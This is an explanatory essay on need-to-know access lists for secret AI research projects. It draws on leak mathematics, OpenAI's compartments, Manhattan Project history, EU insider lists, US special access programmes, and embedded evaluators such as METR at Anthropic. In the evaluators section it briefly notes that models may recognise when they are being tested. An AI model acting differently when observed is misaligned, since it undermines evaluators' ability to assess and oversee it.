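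Grimes's mathematics also needed correcting. His original formula for groups that change in size multiplied the current rate of exposure by all the time that had passed, so as members died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out fell, which is impossible. His *Correction* (2016), published five weeks later, replaced this with a sum of the risk in each period, so the chance can only rise. The change did not affect his conclusions about groups of constant size.

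Grimes's formula caps the yearly rate of exposure at one, however many people know, so several of his biggest conspiracies all take a little over three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) counts in weeks instead, and a similar number of drug-company employees reaches the same chance in 45 weeks. Most of that difference comes from the change of unit. The cap has a negligible effect for a list of a few dozen people.

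In the corrected version, when each person's yearly risk is small, the chance of a leak depends almost entirely on the number of person-years, meaning the number of people who know multiplied by how long they have known. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 per cent, a guess like Conjecture's. Ten people who keep a secret for five years accumulate 50 person-years, and the chance of a leak is about 39 per cent. If the project starts with ten people and adds ten more at the start of each later year, it accumulates 150 person-years and the chance is about 78 per cent. People who have left the project still count. Admitting someone in the last month of a secret's useful life therefore adds far less risk than admitting them in the first, and a lead who is unsure about a candidate can reduce the risk by waiting.

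Even this rule assumes that the risk stays the same from week to week, but a person who has just resigned or missed a promotion is probably more likely to talk than a month earlier. The formulas are useful for comparing a list of ten people with a list of 30, or a divided project with an undivided one, but not for calculating a precise probability that a particular secret will be kept.

### What a short list costs

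Every calculation so far favours keeping people out, because none of them includes what those people would have contributed. Leahy and colleagues at Conjecture listed reasons for sharing information, including catching duplicated projects, checking that people were doing useful work and keeping teams from competing destructively. They also thought that 99 per cent of ideas are valuable mainly as "brain food" for other people. The need-to-know test captures this value poorly, because nobody can name in advance the task that a stray idea will help with.

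The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, disagreed from the start about how much each person needed to know. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. In the spring of 1943 he objected when Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, went to Chicago to discuss plutonium production with the scientists responsible for it. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned after about six weeks, complaining that such tight secrecy would cripple the work.

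Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer largely got his way. He held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could hear about problems from across the laboratory, and Groves reluctantly tolerated it. Spies at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. The colloquium may have helped them learn more, but Fuchs and Hall both worked on implosion, the method used to set off the plutonium bomb, so even a strict list for implosion would have included them.

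The most alarming failure happened at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where factories enriched uranium for the bomb. The physicist Richard Feynman described it in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. Emilio Segrè, a colleague from Los Alamos, visited the plant and found staff handling large tanks of uranium solution without knowing that it could become dangerous. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in one place. It did not know that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction. Feynman told the story three decades later to amuse his audience, and he may have embellished some details.

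Feynman argued against giving the plant only a list of safe quantities, which would have kept the secret, because people could not follow such rules reliably unless they understood how the danger arose. He was allowed to explain it, and the engineers redesigned parts of the plant. A summary was enough for Dr. Chen because she had one decision to make, but the staff at Oak Ridge needed the physics to recognise hazards that no one had foreseen. When ignorance could get someone hurt, the second question in the need-to-know test should outweigh the fifth.

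OpenAI's "tents" are the best-known recent attempt to run an AI laboratory this way. The Financial Times described them in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* dates the start of the changes to the summer of 2024. While OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons before it answers and that staff called "Strawberry", only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the rules separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

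One of the newspaper's sources complained that "you either had everything or nothing". This happens when people inside a tent have no way to share a single answer with someone outside it, and if enough people join to learn one fact, the tent stops being small. The same source, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), said that people were later increasingly getting access to the things they needed without being admitted to others. A need-to-know rule should work this way, and OpenAI apparently took some time to get there. None of these accounts includes a figure for the delay, and their agreement adds little because they all rely on one newspaper report.

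Tents may also have given OpenAI less secrecy than their inconvenience suggested. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from November, cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. If the five are right, a researcher who was barred from discussing a project could still read its code.

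The same story gives a rare indication of how much staff time tighter security can take. In August 2026, according to one of its sources, the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. Will DePue, a researcher who had left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. Several of the employees who had raised concerns also came away with the impression that management put speed ahead of security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

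Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that RAND's specialists were also sharply divided over measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or culture. The specialists did not generally dispute that strong security had these drawbacks or that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the drawbacks in a particular organisation. In RAND's scheme, the constraints become noticeable at level 3 and are likely to change how the whole organisation works at levels 4 and 5.

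A rough calculation can compare the benefit of a shorter list with the loss of help, measuring both in time. Suppose that a secret technique gives a laboratory an eight-month lead and that any leak would wipe out all of it. If each person has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the secret, cutting the list from 30 people to ten raises the chance that it stays secret from 74 to 90 per cent. On average, that preserves a little under six weeks of the lead. If the 20 people removed would have sped up the work by more than that, the longer list is better. If each person's chance is 95 per cent, the same cut preserves about three months.

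Both figures are on the high side for a company that cares only about its lead, because a leak halfway through the eight months would take away only the remaining four. They are too low for a laboratory that, like Conjecture, mainly fears that a technique will speed up dangerous AI everywhere, because a leak would then do harm beyond the loss of the laboratory's own lead. For such a laboratory, keeping the list to ten people may be worth a much longer delay.

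## Writing the list, adding people and removing them

A project lead who decides that someone needs to know must record that decision. Members who only want to check whether they may talk to a colleague need just a list of names. A coordinator who wants to shorten the list also needs to know why each person is on it, and an investigator tracing a leak needs to know who knew what on a given day.

### What to record

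Here is an invented list for the cheaper training recipe, under its codename, Alpine.

| Name | Employer | Reason | Part | Approved by | In | Out | Agreement signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa Osei | Laboratory | Coordinator | All | Chief executive | 2 March, 09:00 | | 2 March |
| Ines Moreau | Laboratory | Project lead | All | Osei | 2 March, 09:30 | | 2 March |
| Tomas Lind | Laboratory | Prepares training runs | Code, settings | Osei | 4 March, 14:30 | | 4 March |
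| Daniel Roth | Laboratory | Compares results between datasets | Results | Osei | 9 March, 10:00 | 30 June, 17:00 | 9 March |
| Priya Nair | Contractor | Keeps the runs going at night | Code | Osei | 11 March, 11:00 | | 12 March |

Each reason describes a task, so a reviewer can later check whether the person is still doing it. A vaguer reason, such as "works closely with the team", might still be true in five years, even if the person no longer needed access. The reasons also leave out details of the recipe, because an entry such as "tests the new twelve-step schedule" would reveal part of the secret to anyone who saw the list.

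Lind can see from the "Part" column that he may discuss the settings with Moreau but not with Nair, who is on the list only for the code. Without the column, members would reasonably assume that everyone on the list may hear everything. Two or three broad parts are enough for most projects, since members have to remember who has which part. Nair's employer matters because her duties come from a different contract, which may end on a different date.

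The "In" column should give the date a person learned the secret, even if nobody had approved them yet. If Roth had helped with early experiments in February, before the laboratory made the project secret, his entry should be February. An investigator who relied on the March date would wrongly rule him out as the source of a leak in late February.

Nair's row shows that she saw the code on 11 March but didn't sign the agreement until 12 March, so for a day she knew a secret she had not specifically promised to keep. Because the list has both dates, Osei can spot the mistake and find out how it happened.

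### Three kinds of list

Conjecture designed its access document mainly to tell researchers whom they could talk to. Two older systems have other purposes. The US Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets the rules for special access programmes, which are secret projects with restrictions beyond ordinary classification. Companies whose shares trade in the EU must keep insider lists under Article 18 of the amended Market Abuse Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024). These lists name people with access to unpublished news that could move a share price, such as a planned takeover, so that the authorities can find out who knew before a suspicious trade.

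| | Conjecture | US special access programmes | EU insider lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | One document per project | A file on each person | One section per piece of information |
| Reason for access | Optional | Written justification | Function and reason |
| Approval | Before access | Before access | The list only records access |
| Signature | Company nondisclosure agreement | Programme agreement, before the briefing | Acknowledgement of legal duties |
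| After access ends | A separate list, in one situation | Debriefing, with duties that continue | Deletion after five years |

A project lead can write Conjecture's access document in a few minutes, because the policy requires only the names of the people who know about the project and the information that can be released. A member who finds that a colleague is not on the list can see in the same document what is still safe to say. To get the first version right, the coordinator and the project lead discuss what the project covers, what people have already written about it and who already knows. But the document need not explain why anyone is on the list, so a new lead who inherits 15 names would have to ask colleagues why a person was added before removing them.

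An EU insider list is much more exact. It gives each person's name, work telephone number, function, reason for being on the list, and national identification number or date of birth, and it records to the minute when their access began and ended. The company must update the list promptly when someone gains or loses access or has a new reason for it. It must also take all reasonable steps to get each person to acknowledge their duties in writing. Each EU country must set the maximum fine for breaking these rules to at least €500,000 for a person and €1 million for a company.

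Exact times matter in share trading because someone can trade within minutes of hearing the news. A rival needs far longer to test a stolen training method, so dates are usually enough for a laboratory's list. But the time is easy to record, and it can clear someone who joined a project in the afternoon if the leak appeared that morning.

In June 2026 the European Commission shortened the form by adopting *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1291* (2026), which extends to all companies a lighter format that had applied only to some smaller ones. Companies no longer have to record a person's surname at birth, home address or personal telephone number, according to Eubelius' *EU Listing Act update*, a law firm's summary. The format applies from 5 July 2026. Arthur Cox's *EU MAR Reforms New Insider List Format Applies from 5 July 2026* (2026) notes that the UK has made no matching change,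 so companies listed in both places face different requirements. The EU's market regulator drafted the format without estimating its costs and benefits. The change therefore shows laboratories which details regulators were willing to drop, but not how often these lists help to catch anyone.

Two shortcuts in the EU format would also suit a laboratory. If a company hires an outside firm, such as a law firm, the company needs to list only one contact person there, because the firm must keep a list of its own staff. The company can also put people who always have access to all inside information in a single section for "permanent insiders", instead of adding them to every new section. A laboratory's coordinator would belong in this section, which should include very few people because any of them could be the source of any leak.

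The EU's retention rules suit AI research less well. A company must keep its list for at least five years after each update, and it counts as an update when someone leaves the list. The European Commission now also requires companies to delete a person's details no more than five years after they leave, so in effect companies must keep those details for exactly five years. That is long enough for a takeover, which usually becomes public within months. A laboratory should instead keep an entry for as long as the secret lasts and for any period afterwards in which it might sue over a leak.

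Special access programmes keep a file on each person, with their access requests, signed agreements, training records, foreign travel, foreign contacts and any security violations. These details help a security officer decide whether someone is still trustworthy. A laboratory that copied the practice would hold a lot of private information about its researchers and would have to protect that information too. For most secret projects, a row like those in the Alpine list is enough.

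### Adding someone

Conjecture's procedure for adding a person to a secret project has five steps:

1. Any member may propose someone.
2. The proposer discusses the person with the project lead.
3. The proposer tells all current members and gives them a chance to object.
4. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides.
5. If everyone agrees, the coordinator may still veto the addition.

Telling all the members about a candidate brings out facts that the project lead may not know, such as that the candidate gossips or is about to join a competitor. Everyone also hears about a new colleague before meeting them. But members may find it awkward to object to a friend's friend in front of the whole team, so they should be able to object privately to the coordinator.

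The coordinator is supposed to use the veto only when they have private information that makes the person a bad choice. For example, a candidate might already know the other two parts of a secret that the laboratory has split in three. Only someone who can see every list would notice. But the veto can leak information, because a team that sees the coordinator reject a candidate everyone likes will wonder why.

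Conjecture accepted that the procedure would take time. In one of its training examples, a researcher at an informal gathering meets someone with an exciting idea related to a secret project, and may never get another chance to talk to them. The researcher may listen but must not discuss the project. Conjecture called this delay "a feature and not a bug". It stops people from admitting a stranger in a moment of enthusiasm, but it also slows the admission of people whom everyone would approve at once.

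One reader of Conjecture's policy objected to requiring consensus to lower a project's secrecy. The reader, who worked at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum where Conjecture posted the policy, wanted one person to decide and thought that slow approvals would do real damage. The rule for adding people is milder than consensus, since one objection only sends the case to the coordinator.

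The policy gives members no deadline for objecting. Suppose that a project has 14 members besides the proposer, and that each independently has a 90 per cent chance of answering a message within a day. The chance that all 14 answer within a day is then 23 per cent, so a proposer who waits for everyone will usually wait longer than that, especially if someone is on holiday. The laboratory could instead treat silence as consent after two days.

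The reader was also worried about a busy coordinator. Someone with great power over a project but little daily contact with it will slow it down by default, so the reader proposed times for answering each kind of request:

| Request | Time for an answer |
|---|---|
| May I share this private project with a particular person? | The same day, and if possible within three hours |
| May we add this collaborator to a secret project? | Two days |
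| May we change the project's level of secrecy? | Five working days |

The reader predicted that without such limits, a team would one day ask why its project had finished two months late, and learn that it had kept waiting for permission to bring in people who sped up the work once they arrived. The reader had no figures from Conjecture to support this and admitted having no general answer to the problem of secrecy. But the proposed times are short compared with the lead they protect. A two-day wait uses up less than 1 per cent of an eight-month lead, whereas a two-week wait uses up about 6 per cent, and a project may add people several times a year. The limits will hold during the coordinator's holidays only if a deputy can decide.

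American special access programmes put more people between the proposal and the decision. Candidates may not nominate themselves, and the nominator must already have access to the programme. The nominator writes a justification, and the candidate fills in a questionnaire or reuses one from the past year. A trained reviewer then checks the papers and may ask for a closer look, but may not reject anyone. If the candidate answered "yes" to any of the questions, a manager judges their need to know, while a security officer obtains current intelligence about the risk. Another official makes the final decision.

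Splitting the work in this way prevents a persuasive project lead from settling the matter alone. It also makes a worrying answer from a useful candidate harder to overlook, because different people judge the candidate's usefulness and answers. The drawback is that every official in the chain learns that the programme wants this particular person.

A laboratory can adopt these rules for refusals without adopting the chain. The official who refuses a candidate must record the reason, and the nominator receives it and may try again. A second attempt must include additional justification and go to the same office, so the nominator cannot seek out a more lenient official. The written record also helps prevent a later coordinator from admitting the same person without knowing about the problem.

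The Department of Defense also allows the offices that oversee these programmes to limit how many people have access by using billets, which are places tied to a post in an organisation. One project might have a billet for a data engineer and two for people who run training jobs. When the data engineer leaves, a successor who passes the same checks can take over the billet. If the project wants a second data engineer, it must justify a new billet. People can therefore discuss whether the work needs another person before anyone has a particular friend or colleague in mind.

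Security staff and system administrators count against the limit too, so a project cannot make its list look short by leaving them out. Someone who serves in two capacities, such as a reserve officer who also works for a contractor, takes up two billets. If one of the jobs ends, the person loses the access that came with it but keeps the access that came with the other.

Billets limit how many people work on a project, but not how many know about it. If a project has 15 billets and replaces five people a year, after three years it will have 15 current members and 15 former members who know at least part of the secret. A laboratory that limits the number of people who know should count both groups.

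### Reading someone in

In special access programmes, a newcomer gets the briefing only after being approved and signing an agreement. Only the Secretary of Defense, the deputy secretary or someone they designate can waive this. The order matters because a person who hears the secret before signing can still refuse to sign, which leaves the organisation with an outsider who knows it.

Newcomers have to sign a confidentiality agreement before they know what they are agreeing to keep secret. To make that fair, the agreement should at least explain their duties, how long those duties last and what happens when the work ends. From the third of their five security levels upward, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND recommend a separate agreement for each compartment that identifies it by codename. The personnel department can then file the agreement without learning what the project is.

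The military briefing covers what the programme most needs to protect and how to protect it. In a laboratory, the briefing should also tell new members who else is on the list, what information can be released and whom to ask when in doubt. New members should practise refusing to discuss the project with a senior colleague, since this is harder than keeping quiet with a stranger. Conjecture told its staff that access to a secret was no sign of status, and that a junior engineer might have access to something a senior engineer did not.

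### Removing someone

When Roth stops comparing results, he no longer needs to hear about Alpine, but he still knows what he learned between March and June. The project lead should therefore move his row to a separate list of former members rather than delete it, because an investigator might otherwise never think to question him. If the row stayed among the current members, Lind might tell him about a discovery made in August.

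Conjecture's policy requires such a list only when a private project becomes secret, and has no procedure for members who leave later. Roth would have to rely on the nondisclosure agreement and his memory of the rules.

Special access programmes debrief anyone who no longer needs access. The person returns all material and identifies the safes they could open. They are reminded that their nondisclosure agreement still applies and that breaking it can be a crime. They also learn what they may put on a résumé, how to get approval before publishing anything related to the work, and whom to call if someone asks about it. The Department of Defense requires the briefer to let them ask questions and to give substantive answers. Signing the debriefing form does not release them from the agreement, which binds them until the government tells them otherwise in writing.

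Under the manual, if someone refuses to sign, the briefer goes through the debriefing aloud in front of a witness, and both of them sign a note of what happened. If security staff cannot find someone within 30 days, they record that the person was unavailable and check whether that person still has any secret material. Both cases normally count as security incidents. A laboratory would face the same problems when an employee leaves after a quarrel or stops answering email, and it would be better off keeping a dated note of its efforts than leaving a blank on the list.

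People who will be away for more than 180 days, including on medical or parental leave, must also be debriefed unless they still need access where they are. The debriefing is meant to stop them receiving new information, since they will remember what they already know. A 180-day threshold is too long for AI research, where a technique may be valuable for only eight months. A laboratory could stop sending people project information after a month's absence and restore their access when they return, without holding the interruption against them.

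Departures from the laboratory are more serious, especially when the next employer is a competitor. In California, where several leading AI laboratories have their headquarters, an employer generally can't stop a departing researcher from joining a rival, but it can make sure that the researcher takes no documents and knows what is still secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, from their second level on, the organisation promptly end all access, recover its devices, have the person confirm that they have returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and remind them of their continuing duties.

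In the exit briefing, the briefer should go through the particular techniques that remain secret, because a vague reminder to respect confidentiality will not help a researcher who has just joined another team working on the same problem. They should also agree on a sentence about the work that the researcher may use in interviews. The briefing should be spoken, because a written summary of the secrets would be very useful to a new employer. The form that the researcher signs can mention only the name Alpine.

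A laboratory can also move anyone who resigns to other work for their notice period. This resembles the cooling-off periods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, at their highest level, for people who move between compartments. If the notice period is three months, a researcher who joins a competitor brings knowledge of the project that is at least three months old. The laboratory loses three months of their help on it, so this makes sense only if they would otherwise have kept learning important things.

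The laboratory can also use the list of former members to tell them when it makes part of a secret releasable. A former member who is not told may stay silent for years about something that everyone else discusses freely, or may read a rumour, assume that the whole secret is out and say too much.

Sometimes a project has to remove a person because of something they may have done. Conjecture's policy provides for immediate dismissal for an intentional leak, but it has no lesser measure for unclear cases. In special access programmes, officials can suspend someone's access at once. They must then notify the person in writing, with a brief reason where national security permits, and the person may reply with relevant facts. The office in charge decides whether to revoke access, and the person may ask it to reconsider. It also warns other offices that have given the person access. This procedure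 lets a project act on a suspicion within hours without treating it as proof. A laboratory should prepare a neutral way to announce a suspension, because the other members will notice that a name has disappeared.

These procedures start only if someone reports that a person has moved. Security officers in special access programmes must report all changes in employment status in writing. A laboratory's personnel department may not know which secret projects an employee belongs to, and probably should not. It can tell the coordinator about every resignation, transfer and long absence, and the coordinator can check the lists.

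### Reviewing the list

Somebody will eventually forget to report a move, so the lists also need regular checks. If people leave projects at random times and nobody reports it, they will stay on the list too long by an average of about six and a half weeks with quarterly reviews, or six months with yearly ones. Conjecture's quarterly cycle only requires a project lead to read a short list four times a year.

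At Conjecture, project leaders were to check both the names and the information that could be released. Project leaders should also check whether each person's reason for being on the list still holds. Moreau might find that Lind stopped preparing training runs in May and now works on another part of the project, in which case his listed reason and part should both change. She should ask Lind himself, because a lead who only glances down a list of familiar names will probably approve them all.

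Special access programmes vet people as well as checking that they need access. Members must report any change that might affect their clearance, and each year they must either confirm their earlier questionnaire answers or fill in a new questionnaire. Those who fail to do so can lose access. A laboratory that did not vet people before admitting them has no answers to update, but each year it could remind members of the rules and ask whether anyone outside the project has shown unusual interest in it.

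Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want reviewers to compare each list with the settings that control computers and doors as well.

### Keeping the list itself secret

Conjecture described its access document as a "minor infosecurity hazard" and stored it in a folder or code repository that only the project's members could open. This is sensible for a small project, because members have to consult the list and already know most of the names. A repository that keeps every earlier version also shows who changed the list and when. Without that history, someone who had improperly added a friend could delete the name after a leak. The European Commission requires companies to keep old versions of their insider lists accessible.

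A list can reveal what a project is about as well as whom to bribe. If a competitor learns that a secret project employs four specialists in data cleaning and one in chip design, it can guess roughly what they are doing. The EU format has a further weakness, because each section starts with a description of the secret, so anyone who steals a section learns both the secret's subject and who knows it.

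Codenames remove that description, though they protect the content of the project much better than they protect the people. If the laboratory stores the key linking codenames to projects separately from the lists, someone who steals the Alpine list learns only that Moreau and Lind work together on something secret. The thief may still guess the subject from their published papers.

The coordinator's collection of all the lists needs stronger protection than any single list. Conjecture wanted to hide even the number of secret projects, and who worked on them, from people with no need to know, and the full collection shows both. It also shows who belongs to several projects, which a spy could use to choose whom to approach first. Only the coordinator and a deputy should be able to open it, and they should keep it off the company-wide systems for personnel records.

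How much of their own list members should see depends on the threat. A researcher needs to know which colleagues are on the project to follow the rules, but doesn't need the reasons, approvals and signature dates. The laboratory can therefore show members the names, the part each person may discuss and the releasable information, and leave the rest with the coordinator. At RAND's highest level of security, however, staff don't know who works in other compartments, so Dr. Chen's question about the recipe has to go through an administrator.

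Such care is wasted if the same names are visible elsewhere. Anyone who can see the attendees of the weekly Alpine meeting in a shared calendar can copy most of the list in a minute, and a mailing list or an open chat channel reveals just as much.

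## Deciding whether outsiders may be on the list

Priya Nair, who keeps Alpine's training runs going at night, is the only person on that list who is not a laboratory employee. Published rules differ on whether someone like her should be included. Conjecture allowed outsiders on the list for any secret, provided they were listed by name. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels. At the highest, only people cleared by one country's government have access, and the laboratory does not routinely share its secrets with foreign staff.

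The two rules address different threats. Conjecture worried mostly about careless talk, whereas RAND designed its top level to defend against the most capable states, which can pressure a researcher's relatives abroad. Some of that level's measures may be impossible without a government's help, so for now most laboratories have to judge outsiders case by case.

The laboratory cannot dismiss an outsider or inspect their computer, however discreet they are, and outsiders have their own employers. Nair's manager sets her shifts, her firm's administrators can read her email, and a colleague covers for her when she is ill. Any of these people could find out about Alpine without being added to the list. Before admitting an outsider, the project lead should therefore ask who else in that person's organisation will learn something about the project, and either list those people or arrange the work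 so that they don't learn it. The easiest arrangement is to give the outsider one of the laboratory's laptops and keep project material off the other firm's systems.

### Research collaborators and joint projects

A collaborator at a university or another laboratory may have a skill that a project lacks. Conjecture's policy treats such a person much like a new colleague when the information is secret. The procedure is shorter for "private" information, the middle level. The employee first checks whether anyone in the collaborator's group already has the information, then explains the risks and says which groups know, and afterwards tells colleagues at Conjecture. Checking first makes sense because the second person in a group to hear something usually adds less risk than the first.

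Conjecture's rule gives each organisation's coordinator access to a secret project that two organisations share. Each side then has someone who can spot an overlap with its other secrets and answer its own staff's questions. The rule also makes the list longer. Two laboratories that contribute four researchers each need a list of at least ten people, and three laboratories need 15, including three coordinators who do no research on the project. Conjecture's coordinator was its chief executive. If both companies made that choice, the head of each would learn what the other had contributed, so competitors might prefer coordinators who don't direct research.

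Both organisations should also agree on one or more people whom they trust to settle disputes. Conjecture included this requirement in its rules for changing a project's level of secrecy. Partners are most likely to disagree about these changes, because one wants to publish and the other doesn't. They should choose the adjudicator before the work starts, because once there is a dispute each side will favour whoever seems likely to agree with it. The stricter of the two levels should apply until the adjudicator decides. An adjudicator who needs the technical details goes on the list like anyone else, but can settle many disputes from a summary that both coordinators have approved.

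Conjecture's policy does not cover what happens when a collaboration ends. The partners should at least keep identical copies of the list and compare them at every review. Otherwise one side may remove someone who has left for a competitor while the other side goes on talking to them.

### When the partners disagree about the danger

Some collaborators will think a technique is dangerous to spread when their partners think it is trivial. A forum post, *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, argues that the partners should keep quiet about it anyway. An "exfohazard" is information that harms nobody who learns it but becomes dangerous if it spreads widely, and the post's main example is an insight that makes AI more capable. Researchers disagree about where the danger from AI lies, and nobody can say who is closest to the truth. If everyone feels free to repeat whatever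 they consider harmless, either the truly dangerous information gets out or people stop talking to anyone who doesn't share their views.

Taken literally, the duty would let a stranger forbid someone to mention birds by declaring birds an exfohazard. The post therefore makes an exception for anything people already knew or later discover for themselves, which they may discuss freely. Under this exception, telling someone a secret makes them no more likely to spread it than they were before.

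One reader replied that people should treat any secret this way. The post's author answered that a personal secret clearly belongs to the person who shares it, whereas a dangerous technique looks like a fact about the world, so a listener who doubts the danger may feel entitled to ignore the request. Another reader asked why anyone should defer to an unrelated third party who objects to somebody else's research. Nobody has to, because only the person who passed on the secret can bind the listener. Another suggestion was that the duty should last only as long as the listener would have needed to find the information alone, so someone who would have worked it out within a week would have to keep it secret for a week.

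The rule's weak point is that independent discovery is hard to prove. A researcher who has heard a hint may drift towards the same idea and sincerely believe that they discovered it independently, as the post admits. Before their first technical meeting, partners can reduce this problem by each giving the adjudicator a sealed, dated note of what they already know. The rule also doesn't stop the listener from using the technique, which may be worse for a company than gossip, so a written agreement has to cover use as well as disclosure.

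### Contractors and suppliers

The Department of Defense admits contractors to its special access programmes through their contracts. A separate addendum lists the programmes that the contract covers, and the contractor's staff may not access any others. A contractor also needs specific written permission to use secret information in its own research. Laboratories should copy that condition, because a firm that labels data or tunes training software for several of them could easily use what it learns from one customer in its work for another.

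The main contractor may not release anything to a subcontractor without a government security officer's approval. The contractor must explain why it is considering that firm and describe the special security requirements. Early conversations must stay on topics of general interest, without connecting them to the agency or the scope of the work. A laboratory can do the same when it asks for quotes. A supplier can price "twelve people to check text in Portuguese for three months" without knowing what the text will train.

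When the contract ends, the contractor follows an approved plan for the remaining documents, equipment and people's access, and may keep secret material only with written authorisation. A contractor's employee can keep their access when they change posts only if they stay on the same contract. If Nair's firm moved her to a different customer, she would go onto Alpine's list of former members that day, even though her employer and her desk had not changed.

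Some outsiders only visit. The Department of Defense logs each visitor's full name, organisation, citizenship, sponsor, purpose, and times of arrival and departure, and keeps the log for a year. Visitors may not give "Self" as their organisation. Security officers can also require a signal, such as a rotating light, to warn people in a secure room that someone present has not been read in. In most laboratories, it is enough for a colleague to announce the visitor.

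The surest way to keep a supplier off the list is to stop relying on that supplier. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is replacing some outside components of its software with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal. Few smaller companies could afford to do the same.

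### Outside evaluators

Evaluators are the hardest outsiders to decide on, because their job is to check what the laboratory says about itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, for three reasons. A model can cause harm inside the company long before then, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the laboratory. But the first two reasons hold regardless of that interest, and both require evaluators to see information that access lists exist to hide.

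In February 2026, METR published the most complete account of how an outsider keeps a laboratory's secrets. METR's staff use an unreleased model's animal codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it means, and they refer to the developer as "[playful-panda] lab". Staff who always do this don't have to check who can overhear them.

At METR, only the researchers on an evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers. Much of its testing software is public or open to its core team, so for each evaluation METR makes a separate copy of the code that only those researchers can open. Otherwise, a colleague might learn something about the new model from a change in the shared code, such as support for much longer documents.

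METR checks recruits' backgrounds and references, and their induction includes the mock questioning described earlier, done one to one and in realistic settings. Staff use a dedicated chat channel to report possible lapses, and METR logs and reviews slips and near misses. It also praises people who handle secrets carefully, which probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes. The account doesn't include the number of slips, so it is evidence that METR takes care but doesn't show how well its precautions work. It still provides good questions to ask any evaluator before admission: who will see the answers, where they will be stored, what name staff will use and what happens after a mistake.

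Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. To estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

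METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with its redaction terms. Anthropic could redact any information that was not public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

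A narrower review had gone more smoothly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of an internal report from August on METR's behalf, and saw only that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Two cases prove little, but the pattern makes sense. An evaluator who sees more will know more that the laboratory cannot safely publish, so readers have to take more of the argument on trust. The evaluator's right to say what has been left out therefore matters more as access widens.

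On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could instead see that material and share reasoned conclusions. They would need expertise and independence, so they could not hold shares in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions.

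Six evaluators are a large addition to a short list. If a project has 15 members and everyone is 99 per cent likely to keep the secret, giving all six full access lowers the chance that nobody leaks from 86 to 81 per cent. The evaluators may be more careful than the staff, since one bad leak would end their organisation's access everywhere. But they create a risk that employees do not, because an organisation such as METR works with several developers. Someone who has read one laboratory's training methods cannot forget them while examining a rival's. A laboratory can ask for different people on each assignment, or for a gap between assignments, if the organisation has enough qualified staff.

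Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every company that builds the most advanced models. On 30 November, he made this one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei argues that the public otherwise has little basis for trusting what companies say about safety.

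The same essay calls for strong security to protect algorithmic secrets. The two aims are compatible as long as evaluators can judge a safety practice without knowing the method it is supposed to make safe. Sometimes they will need to know the method, and the laboratory will have to choose between the two aims. Under such a law, the laboratory could no longer exclude all evaluators, though it might still have a say in which parts of a project they see.

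### Government testers

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to let the government examine powerful new models up to 30 days before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and that the government sees them before any other partner does. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing the models' ability to hack.

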